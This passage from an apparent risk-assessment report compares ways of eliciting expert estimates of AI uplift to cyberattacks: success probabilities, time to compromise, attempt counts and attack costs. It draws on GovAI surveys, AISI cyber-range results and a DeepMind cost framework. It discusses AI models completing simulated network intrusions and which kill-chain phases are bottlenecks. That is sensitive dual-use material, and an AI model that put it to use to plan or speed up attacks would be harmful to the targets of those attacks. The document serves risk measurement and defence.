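A similar problem arises when attackers can complete a tactic in different ways. Experts in the workshop found one tactic hard to average over because attackers could complete it by technical means or by deceiving people. They thought a moderately capable system could help with the deception, but only a strong one could help with the technical route.

The number of questions is another constraint. For the ransomware model, each expert had to give 50 estimates, covering five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors, with a range and reasons for each estimate. Experts then did a second round. Of the 43 experts SaferAI approached, nine agreed to take part. For the other eight models, the team used only the simulated experts. To save effort, it also skipped factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%.

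That cut-off is reasonable for a single tactic. Raising 85% to 100% increases the chance of a successful attack by 18% at most, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. But these increases compound when an attack involves several such tactics. If four tactics each have an 85% chance of success, all four succeed 52% of the time, so an AI system that made all four certain to succeed would nearly double the chance of a successful attack. A model that kept them at their baseline values would show no change.

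The baselines are uncertain because a probability of success requires data on failures, which are scarce. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Targets can report only the attacks they detect, and may keep quiet about those to protect their reputation. Murray and colleagues found few data on how often particular kinds of attacker succeed at particular steps against particular kinds of defender. Data on completed attacks would leave out everyone who gave up, but could still show how long a step took or what it cost.

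### Fixing the time in the question

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also use probabilities, but they fix the time an attacker has. In their worm survey, they asked respondents to imagine a study from late 2025 in which 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with the best AI models, produced an elite exploit within three months of full-time work.

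Respondents therefore had to assume the 25% was true and judge what would follow. One advantage is that researchers could, at least in principle, run the imagined study and count how many hackers succeed. The question also replaces the tier's own time limit. GovAI's moderately skilled hackers can carry out OC2 operations but nothing larger, and RAND's definition of OC2 allows only several weeks.

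GovAI carried out the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who had scored highly in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The first wave ran in July and August 2025, and 13 superforecasters and 8 experts responded, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. The second wave ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts responded. Before the survey, GovAI twice tested the questions on a small group and revised them. Respondents received a 16-page summary of the evidence, which left out GovAI's estimates to avoid influencing their answers.

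The experts' medians are fragile because one person can easily change the median of four answers. GovAI recruited a convenience sample of experts, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. The experts did not discuss their answers and then revise them, as they would have under the IDEA protocol.

In both waves, respondents estimated how capable attackers are without further progress in AI and with the imagined advance. They first estimated the probability that a randomly selected actor in each tier could develop an elite exploit. They then assumed that the actor already had one and estimated the probability that it could complete the remaining work on a worm. The table gives the median estimates for a year of effort without further AI progress. GovAI's tiers correspond to the highest RAND level at which an actor can operate.

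| Highest level | Elite exploit: GovAI authors | Elite exploit: experts | Elite exploit: superforecasters | Remaining work: GovAI authors | Remaining work: experts | Remaining work: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| OC2 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| OC3 | 6% | 1% | 25% | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| OC4 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| OC5 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

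The Shadow Brokers leak provides unusually direct evidence about the second probability, because it let anyone who wanted to build a worm skip the hardest step. WannaCry and NotPetya both came from states, although there are far more lone hackers than states and some lone hackers would probably have been willing to build a worm. That suggests that the remaining work was also difficult. But the opportunity lasted only about three months, until most users had installed the software updates that blocked the exploits. The evidence can therefore support a low probability of success within three months without supporting an equally low one for a year, and Halstead and Righetti do not rule out that lone hackers could finish the work in a year.

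GovAI's change of time limit between the two waves mattered for the same reason. The first wave gave actors three months and the second gave them twelve, to match the annual risk that GovAI wanted to estimate. The imagined AI advance still referred to three months. If 25% of hackers succeed in the first three months and 25% of those remaining succeed in each later three-month period, 68% succeed within a year. If the first 25% are the only ones who can succeed, the figure after a year is still 25%. Respondents had to assume how many more would succeed after the first three months, so they could reach very different answers from the same starting point.

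AI also approached the imagined advance sooner than respondents had expected. The median expert forecast it for 2031 and the median superforecaster for 2029. GovAI now considers these forecasts conservative. Both predate Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is much better at developing exploits than earlier systems. When it published its report, GovAI did not think the condition had been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. However, GovAI found it hard to rule out that such a version would meet the condition.

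### A share of attackers or doubt about all of them

To simplify its analysis, GovAI assumed that all actors in a tier are equally capable. The probability that a randomly selected actor can develop an exploit is then the probability that every actor in the tier can. This probability differs from the share of actors who can, although both are percentages.

The difference between a share and a probability is largest for tiers with many members. Based on its survey, GovAI estimates that the OC2 tier has 10,000 to 100,000 hackers. If its figure of 0.1% for elite exploits is the share of these hackers who can develop one, then 10 to 100 of them already can. If all of them are equally capable, the figure means there is a 99.9% chance that none can. GovAI's other evidence fits the second reading better. States pay millions of dollars for such exploits, and Halstead and Righetti argue that prices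 would quickly collapse if lone hackers could produce them.

The imagined study result, by contrast, is plainly a share, because 25% of the hackers succeed. Suppose 20 hackers are willing to release a worm and each independently has a 25% chance of being able to. The chance that at least one can is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. If the 25% is instead the chance that all of them can, and otherwise none can, the chance that at least one can is 25%. The expected number of capable hackers is five in both cases. An analyst can therefore use either meaning to estimate the expected number of attacks, but has to know which one applies to estimate the chance of at least one attack.

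GovAI's risk model multiplies the capability of a tier by the probability that at least one of its members would be willing to attack. A larger tier changes the result only by raising that probability. Halstead and Righetti later wrote that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better. SaferAI's models include one. Such a parameter would make the size of the tier explicit, but experts would still need to know whether their percentage represents a share of the tier's members or uncertainty that applies to all of them.

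In 2025, Righetti used a share of a group as the condition for an estimate of biological risk. According to Murray and colleagues, the condition was that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The estimate was how much this would raise the probability of a harmful event, such as an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

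Undergraduates are a much clearer group than "moderately skilled" hackers. Universities know how many they have, and researchers can recruit them for studies of harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Percentage points are also easy to convert into numbers of people. In a country with a million such students, an increase of 10 points means 100,000 more who could complete the step, whether the share rises from 1% to 11% or from 40% to 50%. The ratios for those two increases would be 11 and 1.25, even though the same number of people is added.

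Capable students still far outnumber likely attackers, since very few students would want to cause an epidemic. If those few are more or less skilled than other students, the share of all undergraduates who are capable will be a poor guide to the attackers' chance of success.

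## The case for asking how long a step takes or how many attempts it needs

The main argument for asking experts how long a step takes is that they can answer from experience. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, plan their work in hours and days, and one who has done a step twenty times can remember how long it took. She has much less experience to draw on when an analyst asks how many of 100 criminals would succeed, because she has never watched 100 criminals try. A time is also easy to check later, because a tester can keep a log.

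### Progress that a probability can hide

The time a step takes can keep falling after its probability of success has reached 100%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that the models try to take over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The two Astra models look equally capable by probability of success, but they differ in speed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours per run for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. On a real network, defenders would have far less time to notice the faster model. Both models might take longer on a well-guarded network, because the range had automated protection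 but nobody responding to intrusions, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The advantage is smaller when success is rare. Suppose a step takes 5,000 hours on average and AI cuts this to 1,000. In the constant-rate model, the chance of success within eight hours rises from 0.16% to 0.8%. The probability changes by the same factor as the time, so it contains the same information. But an expert may well write 0% both times, as in several of GovAI's median answers, and is unlikely to give the same number of hours both times.

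An experiment with a time limit cannot measure how long a task takes people who don't finish it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND study in which novices and more technical people had eight hours to solve security challenges with the leading chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the help they got from AI was not statistically significant. The result shows that most of them needed more than eight hours, but not how much more. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model carry out tasks by itself, and it solved each one in under an hour with little human guidance. The answer to a question about success within eight hours would have risen from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and could then have shown almost no further progress.

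### The time-to-compromise model

The best-developed model in units of time estimates how long an attacker needs to gain a stated level of access to one component of a system. The estimate depends on the number of known flaws in the component and on the attacker's skill level, which can be novice, beginner, intermediate or expert. McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory built the model to compare two versions of a small industrial control system. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) calls it one of the most successful cybersecurity metrics in practice.

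McQueen and colleagues divide the attacker's work into three processes. In Process 1, the attacker already has an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for one of the component's known flaws. The probability of this is

P₁ = 1 − exp(−vm/k),

where v is the number of known flaws in the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the number of known flaws in a public database, which was 9,447. The formula assumes an even spread of exploits over flaws. An attacker in Process 1 takes one working day on average, whatever the level of skill.

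An attacker without a ready exploit starts in Process 2, picks a known flaw at random, tries to find or write an exploit for it, and moves on to another flaw if that fails. Each try takes 5.8 days on average, so the expected time is 5.8 days multiplied by the expected number of tries. If a component has V known flaws and the attacker can use A of them, picking at random without repeats takes (V + 1)/(A + 1) tries on average. A novice can use 15% of flaws, a beginner 30%, an intermediate 55% and an expert all of them, so an expert needs only one try. With 19 flaws, a novice can use 2.85, which gives 20/3.85 = 5.2 tries, or about 30 days.

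Process 3 is for an attacker who cannot use any of the known flaws, or who faces a component without any. The attacker must then discover a new flaw or wait for somebody else to announce one. McQueen and colleagues assume that a new flaw appears every 30.42 days, which is a twelfth of a year. An attacker who can use a fraction f of flaws needs 1/f new ones on average before a usable one appears. They subtract half an interval, on the reasoning that the attacker starts halfway between two new flaws, and add 5.8 days for making the exploit:

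t₃ = (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8.

For a novice, 1/0.15 is 6.67, so the wait is 6.17 × 30.42 = 187.6 days and the total is 193.4 days. For an expert, the wait is 0.5 × 30.42 = 15.2 days and the total is 21.0 days.

Subtracting half an interval does not fit the rest of the model. McQueen and colleagues assume that new flaws appear at a constant rate, so the average wait is a full interval no matter when the attacker starts. Without the subtraction, the novice needs 208.6 days, which is only slightly longer, and the expert needs 36.2 days, which is almost three quarters longer.

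The overall estimate is an average of the times for the three processes, weighted by how likely each is. An expert attacker who faces 19 known flaws has a 60% chance of having an exploit ready, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 2.9 days. The table gives the published results for the most exposed component of the control system, which had 19 known flaws at first and 11 after security improvements.

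| Skill level | Exploits ready to use | Share of flaws usable | Days with 19 known flaws | Days with 11 known flaws | Days with no known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

The improvements delayed an expert by less than a day. They would barely have changed the probability of success for an attacker who had a month, so time is the more informative measure in such cases.

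The novice's figure of 55.5 days does not follow from the formulas. With 19 flaws, a novice has about a 10% chance of having an exploit ready, an 86% chance of succeeding with another known flaw and a 4% chance of having to wait for a new one. The formulas then give an average time of about 34 days. They closely reproduce the figures for the other three skill levels, and they give about 55 days for the novice if the usable share of known flaws is 10% instead of 15%. A mistake in that input is therefore a likely explanation.

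### Which inputs were judgment

Several of the model's inputs were guesses or one person's opinion, so its answers are less precise than they look. One expert on the team estimated the share of flaws that each skill level can exploit by looking at 20 flaws, and judged that a novice could exploit three. If the expert had chosen two, the formulas would give 67 days instead of 34 for a novice facing 19 flaws.

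The novice's 50 ready exploits came from a public collection that was trivial to use. McQueen and colleagues postulated that the number of exploits grows exponentially with skill, although their values of 50, 150, 250 and 450 do not grow by a constant factor. They chose one working day for Process 1 "somewhat arbitrarily". That falls between the roughly four hours suggested by an experiment and the few days that another author said it takes to prepare an attack.

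McQueen and colleagues use 5.8 days for every try by every attacker, including tries that fail, but the figure is the measured average time between the announcement of a flaw and the release of an exploit for it. The first person in the world to write an exploit may be much faster than the attacker in question, and the average cannot include flaws for which no exploit ever appeared.

They acknowledge that they had not validated the resulting times. Later researchers have mainly changed the model's formulas and data. Zieger and colleagues found several mathematical and methodological shortcomings, replaced the four skill levels with a continuous scale, and added information about how severe each flaw is. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, adapted the model to industrial systems, using data on 2,740 flaws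 in such equipment. They also replaced the calculated number of tries with a fixed one. They counted more than 44,000 existing exploits by 2021, so a model that describes a novice as having 50 ready exploits needs regular updating.

### Expert estimates of the time to find a flaw

An analyst can ask specialists directly how long a step takes, instead of calculating the time from many small assumptions. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, asked experts how much effort a penetration tester needs to find a previously unknown flaw in a software product. They described 16 types of project, each with a different combination of four security measures. They combined the answers using Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

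They found that two weeks gives a 50% chance of finding a severe flaw in any given type of project, and that one working week gives a 95% chance in some types. The second figure assumes that the odd phrase "an eight-to-five-week" means one week of office hours, or about 40 hours, which is the most natural reading.

A companion study supports that reading because its times are similar. *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery* (Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad, 2013) combined the judgments of 21 experts on how long a professional tester needs to find a particular kind of flaw in a company's web application. The combined estimate for a 95% chance of finding one was seven hours if the developers had used none of four security measures, and 53 hours if they had used all four.

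These answers show why the choice of quantity matters. In the constant-rate model, a tester with two working weeks has a 99% chance of success against the well-protected application and practically 100% against the other. Judged only by those probabilities, the four measures would look nearly worthless, but together they lengthen the work more than sevenfold. If all four had the same proportional effect, each would multiply the time by about 1.7.

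These figures are still opinions, and the people who gave them may not be typical of the profession. In *A survey on web application security*, Holm (March 2012) invited members of a penetration testers' mailing list to take part in what appears to be the same research, with a chance to win a $100 gift certificate. People who enjoy this work and are good at it may be more likely to accept, and may base their estimates on their own speed.

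RAND obtained data on a related task, the development of more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no fix when the exploits were made. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had discovered a usable flaw. This is almost four times McQueen and colleagues' 5.8 days for a try, but the two figures don't contradict each other. RAND's is measured from when a particular developer finds a flaw, and McQueen's from when the flaw becomes public. A dataset of finished exploits also leaves out abandoned projects. Experts asked to estimate a time therefore need to be told when the clock starts and how to count attackers who give up.

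### Working time and calendar time

Suppose an amateur spends 60 hours grinding a telescope mirror, mostly on Sunday afternoons, and finishes after 20 weeks. "60 hours" and "20 weeks" are both correct answers to "How long did it take?" If an analyst averages answers of both kinds, the result measures neither working time nor elapsed time.

McQueen and colleagues ran into this problem with the experiment behind their one-day estimate. Teams of two amateur attackers needed about four hours on average, but it was unclear whether this was the team's combined time or the time each member spent. If each member spent four hours, the attack took four hours of elapsed time but eight hours of work, and a lone attacker might need twice as long as the team.

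Working time determines how many attacks a group can carry out in a year, which is why SaferAI counts person-days. Calendar time matters when an opportunity can disappear. The exploits from the Shadow Brokers leak, for example, stayed useful for only about three months. An attacker who spends one day a week on a step that needs 20 days of work could miss that deadline.

The distinction also affects estimates of uplift. In the time-to-compromise model, a novice who faces no known flaws and doesn't search for any spends 187.6 of the 193.4 days waiting for a usable one. An AI system that wrote exploits twice as fast would shorten the process by only 2.9 days. A system that let the novice use as many flaws as an intermediate attacker would shorten it from 193 to 46 days. An expert who thinks about working time saved could miss almost all of this second effect.

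AI systems widen the gap between the two kinds of time. GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours on Zero Energy would be more than a working week for a person, but a model that runs through the night finishes in under two days. A person may also have almost nothing to do in the meantime. In RAND's 2026 tests, the human mainly helped when a process got stuck. "One hour with AI" could mean an hour of a person's attention or an hour of a machine's running time, so question writers need to specify which.

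### The case for counting failures

An attacker can spend 50 days on a single careful attempt or on five attempts of ten days each. The total time is the same, but failed attempts have consequences beyond the time they take.

Some attempts use up materials. A telescope maker who cracks a glass blank needs another one. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and she has only three blanks, her chance of ever finishing is 49%, and a longer deadline will not help. Most computer attacks don't use up materials, but a failed attempt can alert the defender. As the earlier example showed, an attacker who makes ten-day attempts, with a 10% risk of being stopped after each failure, succeeds 71% of the time even without a deadline. An attacker whose single long attempt always works doesn't face that risk. Asking only for the average time would make the two steps look equally hard.

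Some defences work mainly by making attacks fail. McQueen and colleagues suggest software that misleads attackers' scanning tools, so that attackers try exploits that cannot work and that raise alarms. These failed tries delay the attacker a little and give the defender several more chances to notice the attack. The extra chances may be the larger benefit, but an estimate of time captures only the delay, so experts would need to estimate the number of failures to account for them.

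Failures can also help the attacker, because people often learn from them. Attackers can learn from each other's failures too. In RAND's tests, one AI model used the progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that systems may be cheaper to attack again if their owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. An analyst who treats each attempt as a fresh start would underestimate the chance of success in such cases.

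The main difficulty is defining an attempt. In McQueen and colleagues' model, one try covers all the work on one flaw, even if the attacker runs an exploit, sees it fail, reworks it and runs it again. That definition works well for estimating time but poorly for estimating the risk of detection, because the defender could notice every run. An elicitor who cares about detection should ask how many times the attacker will do something the defender could observe.

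Practitioners may also know less about failures than about time. A penetration tester works with the owner's permission, so a failed attempt rarely ends the job, and the tester may have no reason to count failures. SaferAI found that attackers publish little about their failures. For a bottleneck, both the average number of failures and the average time can be infinite, so the elicitor may do better to ask how many of 100 attackers would succeed within, for example, ten attempts.

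### What human time means when AI does the work

Researchers often describe an AI system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans if the system can complete it with a stated reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

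The 16 minutes measure difficulty, as do the first-solve times in SaferAI's questions. They do not measure how long the model takes or how much time it saves an attacker. A task that takes an expert 16 minutes might take a novice a week, or the novice might never manage it, so the same system would save each of them a very different amount of time.

The scale also depends on whose time it uses. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measured AI agents against the fastest 1% of human teams in a hacking competition with thousands of entrants. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.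 If a study's reference group were twice as fast, every horizon in it would be half as long for the same AI systems.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, so the horizon also depends partly on elicitation. The scale is weakest for long tasks, because AISI had only six that take eight hours or more and few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit, so these tasks could no longer be used to measure how much further its abilities went.

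The amount of computation has a large effect on these numbers. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper. A statement such as "the model can do two-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without the token limit.

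Human time helps predict how much computation a task needs. AISI compared human times with the fewest tokens that any AI agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks. The number of tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's. This suggests about a thousandfold increase from one hour to a 40-hour week, whereas the formula gives an increase of 13 to 40 times.

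A penetration tester may have no idea how many tokens a step would take, but she can say that it would take her about three days. An analyst can then use AISI's relationship between human time and computation to estimate the computation, at least for computer attacks. The relationship may not hold for laboratory work, where an AI system cannot test its ideas by running code. AISI has tested it only on security and software tasks, and notes that it may differ in other fields and may change as models become more efficient.

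### Repeated runs on a 32-step attack

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones illustrates these measures over a whole attack pathway. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, starting after the attacker has gained initial access. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

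Until April 2026, no model had completed the range. All of them had a success probability of zero and none had a completion time, so neither measure could have shown that models were improving, but the average number of completed steps could. For example, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from the step count whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

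Since then, a later version of Mythos Preview has completed the range in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. At GPT-5.5's success rate of 30% per run, an attacker would fail 2.3 times on average before succeeding, and would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. But ten runs are a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true chance per run between about 7% and 65%, which would put the chance of at least one success in five runs between about 30% and more than 99%.

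A human expert who fails after 20 hours has lost two or three working days, but she remembers the network when she tries again. An AI system can make ten fresh attempts at the same time, so all ten can finish in the time the slowest one takes. The number of attempts is then limited by the available computation. Failures do the attacker little harm only if nobody notices them, and The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. If each failed run carried a 10% chance of ending the attack for good, a model with a 30% chance of success per run would succeed at most 81% of the time, however many runs the attacker could make.

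The attacker also has to decide how to divide the computation. One long run lets a model find and correct its own mistakes, while several short runs give it more fresh starts. AISI found that no model it had tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With those models, an attacker who had 100 million tokens could make three runs that might succeed, or ten runs of 10 million tokens that would all fail. An estimate of how many attempts an AI system needs is of little use unless the question also sets the number of tokens per attempt.

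## The case for asking what a step costs

Tokens, working days and equipment all cost money, so an expert can cover them with a single cost estimate. The estimate can also include tools the attacker buys instead of making, which an estimate of working time would miss. And criminals can compare the cost of an attack with what it might earn them. SaferAI prefers probabilities, but Google DeepMind has built a framework for cyberattacks around cost.

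### Google DeepMind's framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could sharply reduce the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or very demanding. Those stages have kept complex attacks out of reach for everyone but well-resourced groups. An AI system changes much less if it lowers the cost of a stage that was already cheap.

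The method starts with a "basket" of typical attacks, by analogy with the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a service until it stops working
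- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database queries
- zero-day attacks, which use previously unknown flaws
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

They then looked for bottlenecks in the seven phases of a standard kill chain, using incident data and a study of expert estimates. The next stage is to test AI systems on the bottlenecks to see how far AI lowers the cost of a phase, for example by measuring completion time, success rate and the skill a user still needs. The results go into a "cost differential score", which is higher for systems that could do more to change the economics of attacks.

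A fixed inflation basket doesn't account for people buying more of whatever has become cheaper. Attackers may likewise switch to the attacks that AI has made cheapest, in which case a fixed basket of attacks would understate their savings. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket.

### What ten experts estimated

Rodriguez and colleagues recruited ten offensive security specialists from Google and selected 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. Each expert assessed two attacks. For each phase, they read a detailed description of what the attackers had done and estimated what a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. They gave ranges for the days of work and for direct expenses such as hardware, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They also estimated the least that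 a sophisticated attacker might need.

Seven attacks had two experts each and six had one. The experts then saw a colleague's estimates or comments and could revise their own. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000. Murray and colleagues cite them for the rule that a bottleneck takes at least 10% of an attack's resources.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
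|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives (such as copying data) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

The 10% rule is lenient. If all seven phases cost the same, each would account for about 14% of the total cost, and all of them would be bottlenecks. In the study, the average attack had 2.6 bottlenecks.

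The last row depends heavily on the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020. Without it, the average cost of the final phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share from 17.6% to 11%. If the shares are averages over all 13 attacks, which would explain why they add up to about 100%, the final phase made up about 97% of the SolarWinds estimate. So whether the final phase looks like the most expensive or one of the cheaper ones depends on a single case, which at most two people estimated.

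The experts were also estimating the cost of attacks that had succeeded, and they had a description of how each one worked. The original attackers had to pay for approaches that failed as well, and the study has no data on groups that spent the money and never succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model long since surpassed by newer systems, on 50 security puzzles, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. They published these rates and a heat map of potential cost reductions, but no numerical cost differential score.

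A simple score would weight each phase by its share of the cost. If phase i accounts for a share wᵢ and AI lowers its cost by a fraction rᵢ, the whole attack becomes cheaper by the sum of wᵢrᵢ over all phases. The model did best at avoiding detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues consider mainly relevant to installation and to command and control. Those two phases together take 9.6% of the cost on average, so even if AI made both free, an attack with these average shares would be only about 10% cheaper. Halving the cost of weaponisation would save 18%.

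However, the success rate alone doesn't determine how much an AI system reduces an attacker's costs. Suppose an attacker can have an AI system try a task for $100 and, if it fails, pay a specialist $10,000. If the system succeeds 40% of the time, the expected cost is $100 + 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,100, which is 39% less than hiring the specialist from the start. If the AI attempt costs $3,000, the saving is only 10%. These savings depend on the attacker noticing when the system fails.

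### Relative and absolute cost

A step's cost can be relative, as a share of the total, or absolute, in dollars. Suppose an attack has four phases and AI halves the cost of the first.

| Phase | Cost before | Share before | Cost with AI | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 | 33% |
| B | $27,000 | 27% | $27,000 | 36% |
| C | $14,000 | 14% | $14,000 | 19% |
| D | $9,000 | 9% | $9,000 | 12% |
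| Total | $100,000 | 100% | $75,000 | 100% |

The shares of B, C and D rise although their costs have not changed, and D becomes a bottleneck under the 10% rule. Anyone who saw only the shares might think AI had made these three phases harder.

Shares show where the effort goes, but not who can afford the attack. If an attack's cost falls from $100,000 to $75,000, it is still above the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 level and well within the $1 million budget of OC3. The same 25% saving on a $12,000 attack with the same shares would cut its cost to $9,000, which an OC2 operation could afford. Some developers also word their safety thresholds as cost reductions, which have the same limitation if they don't specify a starting cost.

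The same bottleneck can also look very different when measured by cost than by probability. If a phase accounts for 10% of an attack's cost, making it free saves only 10%. To make the attack ten times cheaper, AI has to lower the cost of phases that together account for at least 90% of the total. But a step that stops nine out of ten attackers cuts the number of successful attacks to a tenth, however little the step costs.

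Relative costs depend on what an attacker's time is worth unless labour is the whole cost. Suppose one phase takes 100 days of work and another needs $50,000 of equipment. At a salary of $500,000, or about $2,000 per working day, labour accounts for 80% of the total. For a criminal who values a day at $200, it accounts for 29%, and the equipment is the larger expense. Google's salaries may be a reasonable guide for a state that competes for the same specialists, but not for a student with a free summer.

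### Earlier ways of pricing an attack

Security researchers used costs long before they worried about AI. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, unless the thief can spread that cost over ten or more thefts.

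Schechter proposed measuring this cost by offering rewards. If a company offers $5,000 for a way into a competitor's product and somebody supplies one, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. To find a lower limit, the company offers a reward for flaws in its own product and fixes each reported flaw until the reports stop. It can then claim that a break-in costs at least as much as the reward.

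The lower limit is much less reliable than the upper one because people can ignore a reward for reasons other than the cost of the attack. In 2016, Google's Project Zero offered a first prize of $200,000 for a powerful way of breaking into Android phones. Nobody submitted a viable entry in six months. By Schechter's reasoning, the cost would be above $200,000, but Halstead and Righetti conclude only that it was at least tens of thousands of dollars. Contestants had to weigh the risk of not winning and the other paid work they could do instead.

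Schechter's use of "anyone" also means that the cost to break is a property of the system, set by whoever can break it most cheaply. Experts who are asked about an actor tier instead estimate what a particular kind of attacker would have to spend, which may be far more.

An attack tree can show several ways of reaching a goal. The analyst adds up the costs of everything the attacker needs, using the cheapest option wherever there are alternatives. For example, a telescope maker might need a glass blank, which costs $150 to buy or $400 to cast, and a testing device, which costs $30 to build or $200 to buy. The lowest total is $180. Later versions add the possible gain, the penalty and their probabilities, and assume that rational attackers go ahead only if they expect a profit. With a cost of $10,000, a 30% chance of gaining $50,000 and a 10% chance of a $20,000 penalty, the expected profit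 is $3,000.

*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) combines such trees with the kill chain. For each phase, the analyst lists the resources an attacker needs, including skills, equipment and software, and the different ways of getting each one. Each alternative gets a cost range and a confidence between 0 and 1. The total cost ranges from the sum of the cheapest alternatives to the sum of the most expensive. In the paper's shipping example, this range was wide, mostly because an attacker could either buy a hardware unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or use something cheaper.

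Their confidence score is harder to defend. For each resource, they average the confidence over the alternatives, and then they multiply these averages together, so 20 resources at 0.9 each give a total confidence of 0.12. They consider this natural because more resources bring more uncertainty. But when an analyst adds up independent cost estimates, the errors partly cancel, so the total may be more accurate in percentage terms than the individual estimates.

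Haga and colleagues had hoped to reduce resource requirements mostly to money, so they first tried to identify likely attackers by matching the total cost to the attackers' assumed wealth. This did not work well, because the wealthiest attacker is not always the most likely one. Money is now only one of five grounds on which their tool rules out types of attacker. The others are time, technical skill, access to the target and willingness to break the law.

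### Market prices and production costs

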